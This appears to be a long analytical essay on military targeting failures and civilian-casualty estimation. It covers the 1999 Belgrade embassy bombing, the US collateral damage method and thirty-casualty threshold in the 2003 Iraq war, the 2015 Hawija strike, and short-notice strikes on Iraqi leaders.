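Fresh evidence was easy to find. The embassy's new address was in the Belgrade telephone book and on the diplomatic list, and American diplomats had been inside the building. A 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody had copied it into a database. Some CIA and Defense Department employees knew where the embassy was, but the people preparing the target never consulted them. Somebody could have asked a former resident of Belgrade what the building in the photograph was, even though, as officials explained more than once, nobody had been looking for the Chinese embassy.

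### The officer who telephoned Naples

One intelligence officer did doubt the location. He did not normally work on targeting and had heard of the nomination by chance, but he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. According to the New York Times, he first raised this with an official at the mapping agency about eight days before the strike, and the official tried but failed to arrange a meeting with the officer who had located the target. The agency later gave the intelligence officer six more images, which convinced him that the building was not the directorate.

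On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer at the American task force in Naples to say he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion, but he did not pass it on before leaving for a training course on the 6th and 7th. He did not yet know that the directorate was on the list of targets to bomb.

He learned this on Friday afternoon, when he returned to his office and found that the strike was set for that night. The bombs fell at about 5:45 p.m. Washington time, so he had a few hours at most. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday. A second officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way.

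Accounts of that last call differ. The officer tried to convey that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters. The people in Naples say they understood him to mean that it was another of the directorate's buildings, and so still a legitimate target. They had the authority to stop the strike, but nobody there thought there was a reason to use it that night. Hamre told the committee that the armed forces let people well down the chain halt an attack, though not start one, and that they had used this power several times during the war.

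The doubts did not reach senior people at the CIA either. In a CIA list of questions, *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the board that considered punishments asked why someone, whose name is blacked out, did not tell his supervisors on 7 May about a conversation suggesting that the building was the wrong one.

The agency later commended the officer who had doubted the target. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that if the officer had stopped the strike, the system would have deserved no credit, because it had no procedure for handling what he knew. A formal way to record doubts might have helped more than a better telephone call. If someone had noted in the target file on Tuesday that the location was in dispute, there would have been three days to settle the matter.

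### How much haste had to do with it

Tenet refused to use "stretched resources or time pressures" as an excuse, both in a message to his staff a week after the strike, which the CIA (1999) released ten years later, and before the committee. For this target, the dates support him on time pressure. The CIA began considering the directorate in March, located it in mid-April and sent the nomination to the military in late April. This was deliberate targeting, with enough time for every step, including a call of a few minutes to a diplomat who had served in Belgrade.

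Earlier, the pressure for more targets had affected who chose them. According to Tenet, the military command made it known in March that it was looking for targets, and CIA staff began working with it to find some. Hamre told a committee member that there had been repeated requests. Clark demanded 2,000 targets because of the same shortage.

The CIA normally advised on which kinds of target mattered and left coordinates to others. The directorate was the only target it nominated during the war. The New York Times traced the nomination to the agency's Counter-Proliferation Division, a small office that tracked the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The CIA had a separate targeting unit, but this office had no experience of targeting or the Balkans. Apparently nobody at NATO or the Pentagon had asked it to nominate this building. That is compatible with Tenet's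 account if the military had put out a general call for targets and the office volunteered one with little idea of how to prepare it. Salon's *Why the Chinese embassy was bombed* (1999) quoted a senior intelligence official who said that nobody on the agency's targeting team had recent first-hand experience of Belgrade.

Haste also harmed the databases over time. Tenet told the committee that the intelligence agencies had for too long diverted people and attention from maintaining databases to current operations. The work was obscure and unrewarding, and managers often cut it first when money was short. Staff put military targets, which could endanger American forces, ahead of places to avoid. Officials at the Department of Defense briefing added that the same staff were often working on targets in both Iraq and Yugoslavia, and admitted that there was always a compromise between speed and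 checking "one more map".

Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reported that in March 1999, two months before the bombing, Tenet had circulated a secret strategy paper that called for keeping databases accurate at all times, rather than just rushing to update them once a crisis began.

Tenet and Hamre both argued that no government could keep an accurate record of every city in the world. Representative Nancy Pelosi was unconvinced, because the United States had chosen to fight in Yugoslavia and had been dealing with Milosevic for about ten years. She said one agency had told the committee that its Yugoslav database was deficient because the country had the lowest intelligence priority. Tenet vehemently denied that the priority was low, but later conceded that the database work might not have been given the same high priority as the region. Pelosi's objection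 seems right, since Belgrade was only one city and the bombing had been under way for more than six weeks when the embassy was hit.

### Reforms and punishments

As part of the reforms, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the mapping agency set up procedures for urgent corrections to the databases, and officials committed to reporting whenever a foreign embassy opened or moved. The government also published new maps of Belgrade and promised that in future wars it would ask other governments where their buildings were.

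Hamre also said that the Joint Staff, which serves the Joint Chiefs, would carefully examine every target nominated in Washington. He expected to recommend that target files for city buildings state how the analyst had located the building and how confident the analyst was. Refineries and railway yards needed this less, because few other things look like them. Tenet went further, wanting the CIA station chief, the defence attaché and others who knew a city to look at each target there and sign off on what the building was.

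Tenet's sign-off was the most likely of these measures to have saved the embassy, because it draws on knowledge from outside the databases, but it is also the hardest to keep up. Hamre immediately warned the committee that American forces had handled 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 war against Iraq, and that in a big war nobody could have "eyes on absolutely every target". Better databases can serve any number of strikes, but they need constant work between wars, when there is least interest in paying for it. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, again raised questions about out-of-date target data.

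Hamre thought the system needed repair, not replacement, because it had worked for 99.9 per cent of the roughly 900 targets attacked. To his knowledge, this was the only case in which staff had placed a target in the wrong building. The 99.9 per cent figure was premature, however. The Pentagon then knew of 30 cases of unintended damage, about a third of the number of deadly incidents that Human Rights Watch later documented, and in 14 of the 30 it had not yet established whether people or equipment were at fault. The embassy error also came to light within hours because the victims had a powerful government, whereas a similar mistake involving an empty office might have passed unnoticed.

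In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and reprimanded or warned six others, including a senior officer and four managers. *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000) quotes a lawyer for one of them, who called them scapegoats for the failure of a system. Tenet's own statement that he would have signed the same package supports the lawyer's view. Another employee later sued, claiming that his boss could have prevented the strike by checking with sources who knew Belgrade at first hand, according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. Tenet had also told the committee that the agency would continue its targeting work, but an official quoted in Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* said that it had quickly stopped.

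### China's rejection and the claim of intent

China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. Crowds demonstrated outside American and other NATO missions, and Beijing postponed military contacts and suspended talks on human rights. The United States apologised and agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the building. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000), China told Pickering that the Americans must have known where the embassy was, that the method of locating the directorate made no sense, and that it was inconceivable that every review had failed. After the CIA announced its punishments, the ministry added that the embassy was clearly marked on American maps and looked nothing like the directorate.

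In October 1999 the London Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken cited unnamed NATO officers, mostly European, who said the United States had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. Pickering had already denied to the Chinese that the strike was deliberate or the work of a rogue group. He argued that the strike had damaged American policy towards both China and Kosovo, and that the errors behind it had arisen separately, some as early as 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war.

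The New York Times interviewed more than thirty officials in Washington and Europe and found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate, though its foreign editor called the CIA's explanation "bizarre". FAIR noted that none of the unnamed officials the Times quoted was identified as European, and that NATO never bombed the directorate, despite its supposed importance. In Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000), William Arkin, the military analyst whose work Lambeth drew on, described the bombing as a simple mistake with a map. FAIR objected that Arkin had interviewed only American air staff for his own Washington Post investigation.

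Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the government under suspicion, so nobody outside it can exclude a deliberate attack. A mistake is still much more likely. In internal CIA papers from 1999, which the agency released a decade later, officials writing to one another treated the strike as an error. The accusation rests on anonymous officers, and a plot would have depended on a series of reviewers in Washington and Europe failing to ask a simple question. The failures look implausible when listed together, as China said, but most of them had the same cause. Each reviewer relied on a location that nobody had checked against anything else.

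## Estimating civilian deaths before a strike: Iraq 2003

The planners who set the Belgrade strike for midnight had carefully estimated the danger to civilians, but they had identified the wrong building. By the time the United States and Britain invaded Iraq four years later, US Central Command, which ran the war, had spent months estimating how many civilians would die in a strike on each preplanned target. Strikes with an estimate above thirty deaths went to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for approval.

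### From a blast radius to a casualty figure

An analyst first needs to know how far away the weapon can do harm. In *U.S. Military Works to Avoid Civilian Deaths, Collateral Damage*, Rhem (2003) reported a Central Command official's rough estimate that a 40-pound bomb might cause damage within 60 or 70 feet, and a 2,000-pound bomb as far out as 600 feet. Since area grows with the square of the distance, the larger bomb endangers roughly 75 to 100 times as much ground.

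Analysts then allow for error, because the bomb may land away from the aimpoint and the coordinates may be slightly off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out the method that American forces used after the invasion. Analysts take the distance from the aimpoint within which nine weapons in ten should land, and the distance from the coordinates within which the target's true position should lie nine times in ten. They square both, add the squares and take the square root. If the two distances were 12 and 5 metres, the combined error would be 13 metres. The radius for each weapon includes this error as well as the reach of its blast and fragments.

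The next step is to draw that radius on an image of the target and look for civilian buildings inside it. The image should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggests that the area has changed.

Analysts cannot count the residents of an enemy city, so they use tables of population density, which give the usual number of people for a given floor area by day and by night. They multiply the estimated number of people in each building by a casualty factor, the share of occupants they expect the weapon to harm, and add up the results. The 2015 edition of *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* has separate tables of casualty factors for guided bombs, unguided bombs and artillery.

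In 2003 computers did much of the work of estimating civilian deaths. The military nicknamed the software "bugsplat", because it drew the expected damage from a bomb as an irregular blot, like an insect on a windscreen. According to Human Rights Watch, the model helped planners find the way to destroy a target with the fewest civilian casualties. A Central Command official said it was fast enough to use on targets that emerged during the war.

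The Pentagon's briefing slides list five ways of reducing harm, which affect different parts of the casualty estimate. A smaller bomb reduces the radius of damage. A fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the building contains some of the blast and fragments. Changing the aimpoint or angle can send debris away from the neighbours, and striking at a different hour changes how many of them are at home.

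### A worked example

Suppose planners want to destroy a military communications building with no civilians inside. Three groups of civilian buildings are within range of a 2,000-pound bomb. All the numbers here are invented.

| Civilian buildings | People at night | People by day | Share killed by a 2,000-pound bomb | Share killed by a 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats across the street | 80 | 30 | 30% | 10% |
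| Houses behind the target | 60 | 25 | 15% | 0% |
| Workshops | 0 | 40 | 10% | 0% |

For a night attack with the large bomb, the analyst expects 24 deaths in the flats (80 × 0.30) and 9 in the houses (60 × 0.15). The total is 33, so Rumsfeld would have to approve the strike. With the small bomb and the delayed fuze, only the flats are at risk, and the estimate falls to 8. The air commander could probably approve that without asking Washington.

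If the small bomb could not reach equipment in a deep basement, planners could keep the large bomb and attack by day, when most residents are out. This lowers the estimate to about 17 deaths (9 in the flats, 4 in the houses and 4 in the workshops). But the method leaves out people walking and driving past during the day. The real reduction in deaths is therefore smaller than the estimated one, and on a busy street there may be none.

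The estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of residents. If the analyst had put 70 people in the flats instead of 80, the first estimate would have been exactly 30, and commanders might not have needed to refer the strike. If fleeing families had moved in, doubling the number of residents to 160, the small bomb would probably kill 16 people, but the estimate in the target folder would still be 8.

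### Five levels, and usually no number

Under the method the Joint Chiefs of Staff described in 2009, analysts go through up to five levels. At each one they rate the risk low or high, and they normally stop at the first low rating.

At the first level, the analyst confirms positive identification of the target and draws a radius around it wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If nothing civilian or protected is inside the radius, and the target has no civilian use or hazardous contents, the commander may use nearly any of those weapons. Otherwise the analyst considers guided weapons as a class at the second level, then particular weapons and warheads at the third. The fourth level requires a fuze that makes the bomb explode inside the target or below ground. Each level narrows the commander's choice of weapons, which can make the attack less effective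 or more dangerous for the crew.

Analysts estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth level. Some targets must go to that level regardless of the weapon, including those with both military and civilian uses. Analysts count everyone inside these targets as a civilian casualty. If a target gets a low rating at an earlier level, its folder may contain no casualty figure.

A strike can get a low rating even when planners expect some harm. For the first three levels, the radius ends where a person in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious or fatal wound from fragments or debris. If fifty people stood just beyond that line, as many as five might be seriously wounded or killed. At the fourth level, the limit is less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby civilian buildings. The Joint Chiefs admit that nobody had worked out the effects of debris thrown up by the blast,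 although troops had seen that this debris was a significant danger.

The Joint Targeting School (2026) still had casualty worksheets and tables of weapon radii in its course syllabus in August 2026.

### What the figure leaves out

The Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat the result as "ground truth", and require analysts to tell them its assumptions and uncertainties. The method assumes that weapons work properly and arrive as planned. It also leaves out people whose presence analysts could not reasonably have predicted, including passers-by. A large family gathering in one of the flats in the example would not change the estimate unless somebody had seen the guests arrive.

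Misidentifying the target distorts an estimate more than any of these. According to the 2009 instruction, most incidents of collateral damage come from hitting a misidentified target. If analysts mistake a family's home for a command post, they count the family as enemy staff and estimate zero civilian deaths in the house, though their estimate for the neighbours may be excellent. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method's first question to make clear that positive identification is not mainly the estimator's job. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the estimate cannot serve as a second check on what the target is.

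The figure also excludes people outside the radius who are later harmed by the loss of a service. In March 2003 American forces attacked two electrical stations at al-Nasiriyya in southern Iraq. They hit the first with cruise missiles carrying carbon fibres, which were meant to short-circuit the equipment without destroying it. The short circuit started a fire that burned three transformers. An aircraft strafed the second station the next day. Human Rights Watch's *Preplanned Targets*, a chapter of *Off Target*, reports that the city was without power for thirty days. The hospital had to drop some services, and people dug up pipes outside their homes to find water, which was often contaminated. The hospital's director said nobody had died directly from the power cut, but he described infections from the water. A good casualty estimate for the stations could have been close to zero and would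 not have counted these infections.

Few outsiders can judge how accurate the estimates are overall. Defense Daily carried a proposal to check them for systematic error in both directions, because estimates that are too high also keep commanders from making strikes they could safely have made. The Pentagon replied, Defense Daily reported, that the process is rigorous and that staff routinely update it with data from actual strikes.

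### Fifty approvals and twenty targets

Air commanders needed Rumsfeld's approval for any planned strike they thought likely to kill more than thirty civilians. They proposed more than fifty such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved all of them. *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003), published in the New York Times on 20 July 2003, is the original report of his role. It drew on an internal briefing by Lieutenant General T. Michael Moseley, who had commanded the air war, and an interview with him.

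Human Rights Watch, citing a Washington Post article of the same day, gives the limit as thirty "casualties", which is stricter than thirty deaths if the wounded count too. A senior Central Command official gave the organisation a different account of the approvals. Staff had listed 24 to 28 targets with high collateral damage estimates, all directly connected with the command of Iraq's forces, and had briefed them "all the way to Bush". The review had begun with more than 11,000 aimpoints. Planners dropped many and found ways to reduce the harm at many others. The official said, "We hit twenty of these high collateral damage targets."

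The official describes a reduction from 11,000 to 20, while Gordon reports that Rumsfeld refused none of the more than fifty strikes that commanders proposed, but these numbers count different things. The 11,000 are aimpoints, not targets, and nobody claimed that each threatened thirty civilians. The 20 are targets that American forces hit. Commanders may have proposed several strikes on one target, and some approved strikes may never have taken place. Gordon's count may also include targets that came up during the war, too late for a list that staff had prepared in advance.

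Moseley's own statistics also include fifty short-notice attacks on Iraqi leaders. These can hardly be the same fifty strikes that commanders referred to Rumsfeld because of high estimates of civilian deaths, since a Pentagon source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of the attacks on leaders. The two groups probably overlap, but without a published list of the approvals nobody can say by how much.

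Later accounts have made the figures less clear. In 2009 Senator John Kerry asked the Pentagon about the policy and, citing the New York Times report, put the threshold at fifty deaths instead of thirty. According to Common Dreams, the published record has the word "deleted" in place of the answer. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up* quotes a book by Andrew Cockburn, which says that commanders requested clearance at least fifty times and nobody ever refused it. Cockburn's source is also Moseley, so his account isn't independent confirmation.

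### A restraint or an allowance

Marc Garlasco recommended about fifty strikes on important Iraqis as a defence intelligence analyst and later worked for Human Rights Watch. He told 60 Minutes in 2007 that killing up to twenty-nine people in a strike against Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", but that at thirty the planners had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush.

(Garlasco's version also differs slightly from Gordon's. In the worked example, an estimate of exactly 30 would go to Washington under Garlasco's rule and stay with the commander under Gordon's.)

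Business Insider took this to mean that the Pentagon was willing to kill up to 29 civilians to get Saddam. Garlasco's words suggest that people who worked with the number every day came to treat any estimate below it as acceptable. Being under the threshold did not make a strike legal, but planners who had a number to stay under could easily forget that, particularly if nobody above them asked about a strike expected to kill 25 civilians.

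Sarah Holewinski, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, defended such thresholds in Defense Daily. She argued that only a set number forces the military to discuss, before a campaign, which civilian casualties are acceptable. Her argument is strongest where the number causes staff to change a plan. The Central Command official's account suggests that this often happened in 2003, though he had an interest in saying so. The US armed forces dropped the casualty threshold from their doctrine in 2018.

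Rumsfeld's approval of all fifty proposals does not show whether his review had any effect. Cockburn called higher approval "pretty much pro forma", and he may be right. But if planners expect a hard question from the Defense Secretary, they will withdraw or redesign their weakest proposals before he sees them, and the rest will tend to pass.

The distribution of estimates would be better evidence. If planners were adjusting their assumptions to avoid a referral, unusually many strikes should have estimates of 27, 28 or 29 deaths, and few should have estimates of 31 or 32. Planners who chose smaller bombs to avoid a referral would produce a similar cluster, so the estimates would also have to be compared with actual deaths. The published record of the 2003 war does not allow either check.

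### How the preplanned strikes turned out

Human Rights Watch investigated for a month in Iraq after the invasion and found that preplanned attacks on government buildings had led to few known civilian casualties, even in crowded parts of Baghdad. A 5,000-pound bomb exploded deep inside the headquarters of the Baghdad Emergency Forces and destroyed it without breaking the windows of an apartment complex a few hundred yards away. At the Ministry of Information, American aircraft dropped thousands of inert metal rods to remove the antennas from the roof. The building remained standing, and the church next door suffered little more than broken windows.

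The attack on the Baghdad fairgrounds was a harder test of the method. Iraqi intelligence officers had moved into the exhibition buildings and into a maternity hospital across the street, which most of the staff and patients had left two weeks before. On the morning of 2 April, nine 2,000-pound bombs hit the fairgrounds about a hundred yards from the hospital. One person died in the street, where the method does not count people, and about 25 suffered minor injuries, mostly from glass. The angle of attack and, it seems, delayed fuzes directed much of the blast away from the hospital.

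Careful estimates only partly explain these results. Many government compounds had high walls and kept civilians out. People in Baghdad expected the attacks, and the area around the main palace had been deserted for days. The American strategy was also to avoid power plants, bridges and public water facilities. However, Human Rights Watch questioned the legality of attacks on television facilities, which killed nobody, and could not see what military purpose the strikes on al-Nasiriyya's electricity supply had served.

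If "high collateral" meant more than thirty expected casualties, the twenty such targets that Central Command hit should have produced over 600 in total. Human Rights Watch found far fewer from preplanned strikes on government buildings. Its investigators may have missed some of the dead and wounded, but it seems more likely that the estimates for preplanned targets were too high, perhaps because analysts assumed normal occupancy in districts that people had already left.

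Short-notice attacks on Iraqi leaders went much worse. In June 2015, the estimate for a preplanned strike in another war was far off in the other direction.

### Hawija, June 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s from the American-led coalition against ISIS bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq. The bombs set off the explosives in the factory, and the second explosion wrecked much of the surrounding district. A Dutch commission put the death toll at 70 or more, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*. Researchers from Utrecht University and two civil-society groups, PAX and Al-Ghad, counted at least 85 dead.

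This was deliberate targeting, although the coalition hurried it. U.S. Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) records the steps. Intelligence agencies vetted the target, and the CIA agreed that it probably belonged to ISIS but noted that there might be collateral damage in the residential neighbourhood next to it. A working group considered the factory on 28 May. A board validated it at three o'clock the next afternoon, and at six the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General James Terry, approved it for an expedited strike. He expected the factory's loss to "moderately degrade" the group's ability to make car bombs for one part of the front.

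According to The Intercept (2022), which went through the American files on the strike, analysts preparing the collateral damage estimate (CDE) found only one civilian structure that the weapons might affect, a shed. Central Command's chief of targets wrote in an email that his staff had "spent hours working and reworking this target just to make the CDE 'executable'". He offered this as proof of care, and some of the work may well have gone into protecting the neighbours from the bombs. But he was also describing people working towards an approval, and none of their work accounted for the explosives in the factory, because the estimation method excluded them.

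The edition of the instruction then in force stated that nobody could consistently measure or predict the damage from secondary explosions, and told commanders to "remain cognizant" of the risk. The chief of targets called his estimate "perfectly accurate", and within the rules of the method it may have been. But satellite images showed that the explosion destroyed 136 buildings and damaged another 544, according to U.S. Central Command's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015). Of the destroyed buildings, 25 were in a residential area about 500 feet to the north.

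The army's investigator concluded that the Hawija strike was proportionate because the evidence available beforehand gave no reason to expect civilian casualties. He pointed to thirteen other bomb factories that the coalition had attacked without collateral damage. But thirteen is a small number. Even if one such strike in five caused a disaster, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of thirteen strikes without one. Some of the thirteen attacks also came after Hawija, so nobody could have relied on them beforehand. The Hawija factory was also exceptionally large. Airwars, a group that monitors air strikes, found a Dutch foreign ministry email from June 2015 that put the stored explosives at more than 18,000 kilograms and called it the largest ISIS bomb factory ever. The email's month alone does not show whether anyone knew this before the attack.

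The investigator also wrote that anyone attacking such a factory should reasonably assume some secondary explosion. That is hard to reconcile with his finding on proportionality, because a commander who expects an explosion next to a neighbourhood expects some danger to the people in it, whether or not the method counts them.

The chief of targets thought it impossible to estimate the second explosion "with any level of accuracy". Sarah Holewinski Yager, the former adviser who defended thresholds, told The Intercept that planners could at least have known that there were explosives and roughly how large the explosion might be. Her position seems stronger, because the distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the quantity of explosive. A planner who guessed the quantity wrong by a factor of ten would get the radius wrong by a factor of only about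 two, and even a poor guess would have included the nearest houses.

The method already accounted for some dangerous contents. Under the 2009 instruction, if a target might release a chemical, biological or radioactive cloud, a specialist agency estimated the casualties from the cloud and analysts added them to the total. This procedure applied to a fertiliser plant but not to a store of several tonnes of explosive, even though the purpose of bombing the store would presumably be to destroy the explosive.

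### The Dutch findings

The Dutch could have refused to carry out the attack, because each country in the coalition had an officer, the "red card holder", who could veto strikes by its aircraft. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* reports that documents the Dutch defence ministry released in 2020 show the Dutch officer knew before the attack that the danger to civilians might be greater than estimated. The Netherlands went ahead after the Americans advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night.

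On 27 January 2025, the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) received the report of the commission led by former minister Winnie Sorgdrager. The commission found that the risks had been known and that the defence minister at the time, Jeanine Hennis, had misinformed parliament, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). She had told members that the pilot could have called off the attack, but the pilot had no say. According to PAX's summary of the findings, the factory was in a populated area, displaced people were living there, nobody knew how much explosive it held, and the Dutch had poor access to the intelligence behind the target.

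The case for striking an industrial district at night is weaker if displaced families have taken shelter among the workshops, because they are there at night too, and probably asleep. A late strike is normally a sound precaution because such districts usually empty in the evening. The tables of normal occupancy cannot show whether families are sheltering there, but someone with recent knowledge of Hawija could have pointed it out.

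The harm continued long after the explosion. The Intercept, citing research by PAX and its partners, reported damage to 1,200 businesses and 6,000 homes, far more buildings than the Americans counted from images. Damage to the electricity network left people with less clean water, as it had at al-Nasiriyya.

The Dutch government apologised in March 2025 and promised reforms. The defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, repeated the apology in person in January 2026. Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026) quotes him as blaming "inaccurate intelligence". In a letter to parliament that year, the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2026) maintained that the attack itself had been lawful. Its lawfulness depends on what harm the attackers could have expected. The CIA had warned about the houses, and the Dutch officer with the veto already doubted the estimate.

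## Strikes on Iraqi leaders at short notice

The American air command in the 2003 war treated three kinds of target as time-sensitive: Iraq's leaders, its supposed weapons of mass destruction, and terrorists. The command's statistics, in the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), list 156 missions against such targets between 19 March and 18 April, including fifty attacks on leaders. Aircraft already in the air flew another 686 missions against mobile or otherwise important targets outside the three categories. According to Human Rights Watch, none of the fifty attacks on leaders killed its intended target, and the four that the organisation investigated killed 42 civilians.

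### From a tip to a bomb

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*, the air force normally took several hours in the 1991 war to process the intelligence on an Iraqi Scud missile launch and get aircraft to the launcher. By then the launcher had left. Before the 2003 invasion, Moseley's staff rehearsed a faster method three or four times at Nellis, an air base in Nevada.

The process began with an informant's report, a sighting by troops or an intercepted telephone call. Analysts turned this information into coordinates. A team in the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia estimated the civilian harm and looked for ways to reduce it. If commanders approved, a controller radioed the coordinates to an aircraft that was already flying. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, reported that strikes usually came about an hour after the sighting, but often after as little as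 twenty minutes.

Major General Stanley McChrystal described the review to foreign reporters on 3 April (U.S. Department of State, *Coalition Targeting Procedures*, 2003). Staff had time to check that a preplanned target was what and where they thought it was. Officers could not put an emerging target through "a complicated vetting process", so they gave it a quicker legal review and applied "pre-thought out criteria". He said that intelligence was usually imperfect and that forces sometimes let a valuable target go because they were not sure enough.

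Officials could use criteria written in advance to decide that Saddam Hussein was worth bombing, but someone still had to find out whether he was in a particular house.

*Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) quotes a sergeant on the targeting team who said that high estimates could still go up to the Defense Secretary, as with preplanned strikes. He or she also said that estimators learned only on the job. The operations centre had tripled its staff to nearly 2,000 for the war, and only about 43 per cent had formal training in its work.

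### Al-Mansur, 7 April 2003

By 7 April American troops were inside Baghdad. Intelligence suggested that Saddam was meeting in al-Mansur, a residential district, perhaps with one or both of his sons. Accounts of the tip differ. Human Rights Watch cites press reports of an intercepted satellite telephone call, which a human source was said to have confirmed. *The Baghdad Strikes* (2003), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that informants saw Saddam enter a restaurant.

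The information took 35 minutes to reach a bomber. It went to the operations centre, then to the National Imagery and Mapping Agency for coordinates, and back to the Gulf, where staff chose a B-1 that had just refuelled over western Iraq. A controller in a radar aircraft passed on the order. The bombs exploded 12 minutes later, 47 minutes after the tip (45 by McChrystal's account). Officials told the magazine that most of that time went on discussing whether to attack.

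The crew described their part the next day in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing 405th Air Expeditionary Wing* (2003). The controller told them this was "the big one", but they did not know who was supposed to be there. They read the coordinates back to the controller, checked them again after entering them in the weapons, and compared them with images stored on board. These checks could catch a wrong digit, but they could not show that the wrong building had been chosen, and neither could the database comparison before the Belgrade embassy strike. Cloud covered the district, so the crew never saw the building.

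The aircraft carried 24 satellite-guided bombs, all of the 2,000-pound class. Staff gave the crew two aimpoints and asked for two bombs on each. The crew first dropped two bombs with hardened cases, built to bury themselves before exploding, and about three seconds later dropped two more with fuzes set to a 25-millisecond delay. The wing's commander, Colonel James Kowalski, said that the hardened version had roughly half the explosive power, which made it more useful in a crowded area. He also said that nobody had really thought of using such a large weapon in that kind of area. Staff had evidently tried to limit the damage, but they could not choose a smaller bomb with this aircraft.

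The explosions left a huge crater where three houses had stood and killed about eighteen civilians. Ahmad al-Sibi, who lived behind the crater, told Human Rights Watch that his house had become "like a wave of water". He said there had been no sign of Saddam or anyone from the government. A Defense Department official told the organisation that the collateral damage estimate was inadequate because staff lacked time.

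That explanation is hard to reconcile with Kowalski's account. He told the magazine that the bomber, which flew below the speed of sound, could have arrived six minutes sooner at full speed if the target had been considered "fleeting". If a six-minute delay was acceptable, there was presumably time to spend six minutes on a better estimate.

The day after the strike, McChrystal called it "very, very effective" and its speed "extraordinary" (CNN, *Pentagon Briefing*, 2003). He said the damage assessment so far was "essentially a hole in the ground" and that he had no firm information about who had been there. Ten days after the strike, the air force announced that the crew had received Distinguished Flying Crosses (Cunningham, *B-1 crew members receive Distinguished Flying Crosses*, 2003). The crew had earned the praise for accuracy, since the bombs had hit their assigned target. In May, Vice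 President Dick Cheney said he thought the strike had killed Saddam, but Saddam had survived.

### How Human Rights Watch investigated

Human Rights Watch's *Summary and Recommendations* describes how three researchers, including a military analyst and a lawyer, worked in ten Iraqi cities from 29 April to 1 June 2003. They chose their first sites from press reports of civilian deaths collected during the war. At each site they looked for craters and weapon fragments, recorded positions by satellite, and tried to interview victims, witnesses and soldiers from both sides. They also read thousands of medical records in more than a dozen hospitals, and questioned American and British officials afterwards. With one exception, they could not interview members of the Iraqi forces.

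They studied four attacks on leaders in detail:

| Place and date | Intended target | Weapons | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam Hussein | Four 2,000-pound bombs, up to 40 cruise missiles | 1 |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra, 5 April | Ali Hassan al-Majid, commander in the south | Apparently two 500-pound bombs, one of which missed | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam Hussein | Four 2,000-pound bombs | About 18 |
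| Al-Karrada, Baghdad, 8 April | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | Two bombs | 6 |

The six people killed in al-Karrada were from a family that had been sheltering with relatives a mile away and had gone home to fetch belongings. A baby survived. American forces captured Watban about a week later.

These figures can't reliably be scaled up to all fifty attacks. The researchers went where the press had reported civilian deaths, so their four cases are probably worse than average. But the 42 deaths are not the full toll. Human Rights Watch recorded 49 more in al-Shatra and al-Rashidiyya, from strikes that may have been aimed at leaders, but it could not confirm the targets.

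The finding that all 50 attacks failed is based on what later happened to the people the Americans were hunting, not on the site visits. By mid-November 2003, Central Command counted 40 of its 55 most wanted Iraqis as captured, surrendered or dead, and the other 15 as still at large.

### A fix good to a hundred metres

Many Iraqi leaders used Thuraya satellite phones, which contain a satellite-navigation chip. American intelligence could intercept the signal and read the phone's position from it. According to the manufacturer, that position was accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could be anywhere in a circle of about 31,400 square metres.

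The bombs used at al-Mansur were much more accurate, with half expected to land within 13 metres of the aimpoint. Errors of 100 metres and 13 metres give a total of about 101 metres under the method for combining errors that the Joint Chiefs later published. This is a rough use of the method, because the two figures measure accuracy differently. Even a perfect bomb would have reduced the total error by less than a metre.

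If each house, with its garden and share of the street, takes up 500 square metres, the circle contains about sixty houses. An analyst can measure the position of any one of them almost exactly, and the bomb will hit it, but the telephone signal gives no reason to pick that house over the others. If the bombs destroy three houses, as they did at al-Mansur, the chance that the right one is among them is about one in twenty.

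Even with a better chip in the phone, somebody would have had to guess which building the caller went into. A Thuraya user has to stand outdoors with a clear view of the sky, so an exact position would mark a garden or a pavement. The signal also did not show who was using the phone. Iraqi leaders may have used the phones as decoys, since the press had long reported that the Americans tracked al-Qaeda through them. On 3 April, four days before the al-Mansur strike, Central Command told its own troops to stop using Thuraya phones because the service might be compromised.

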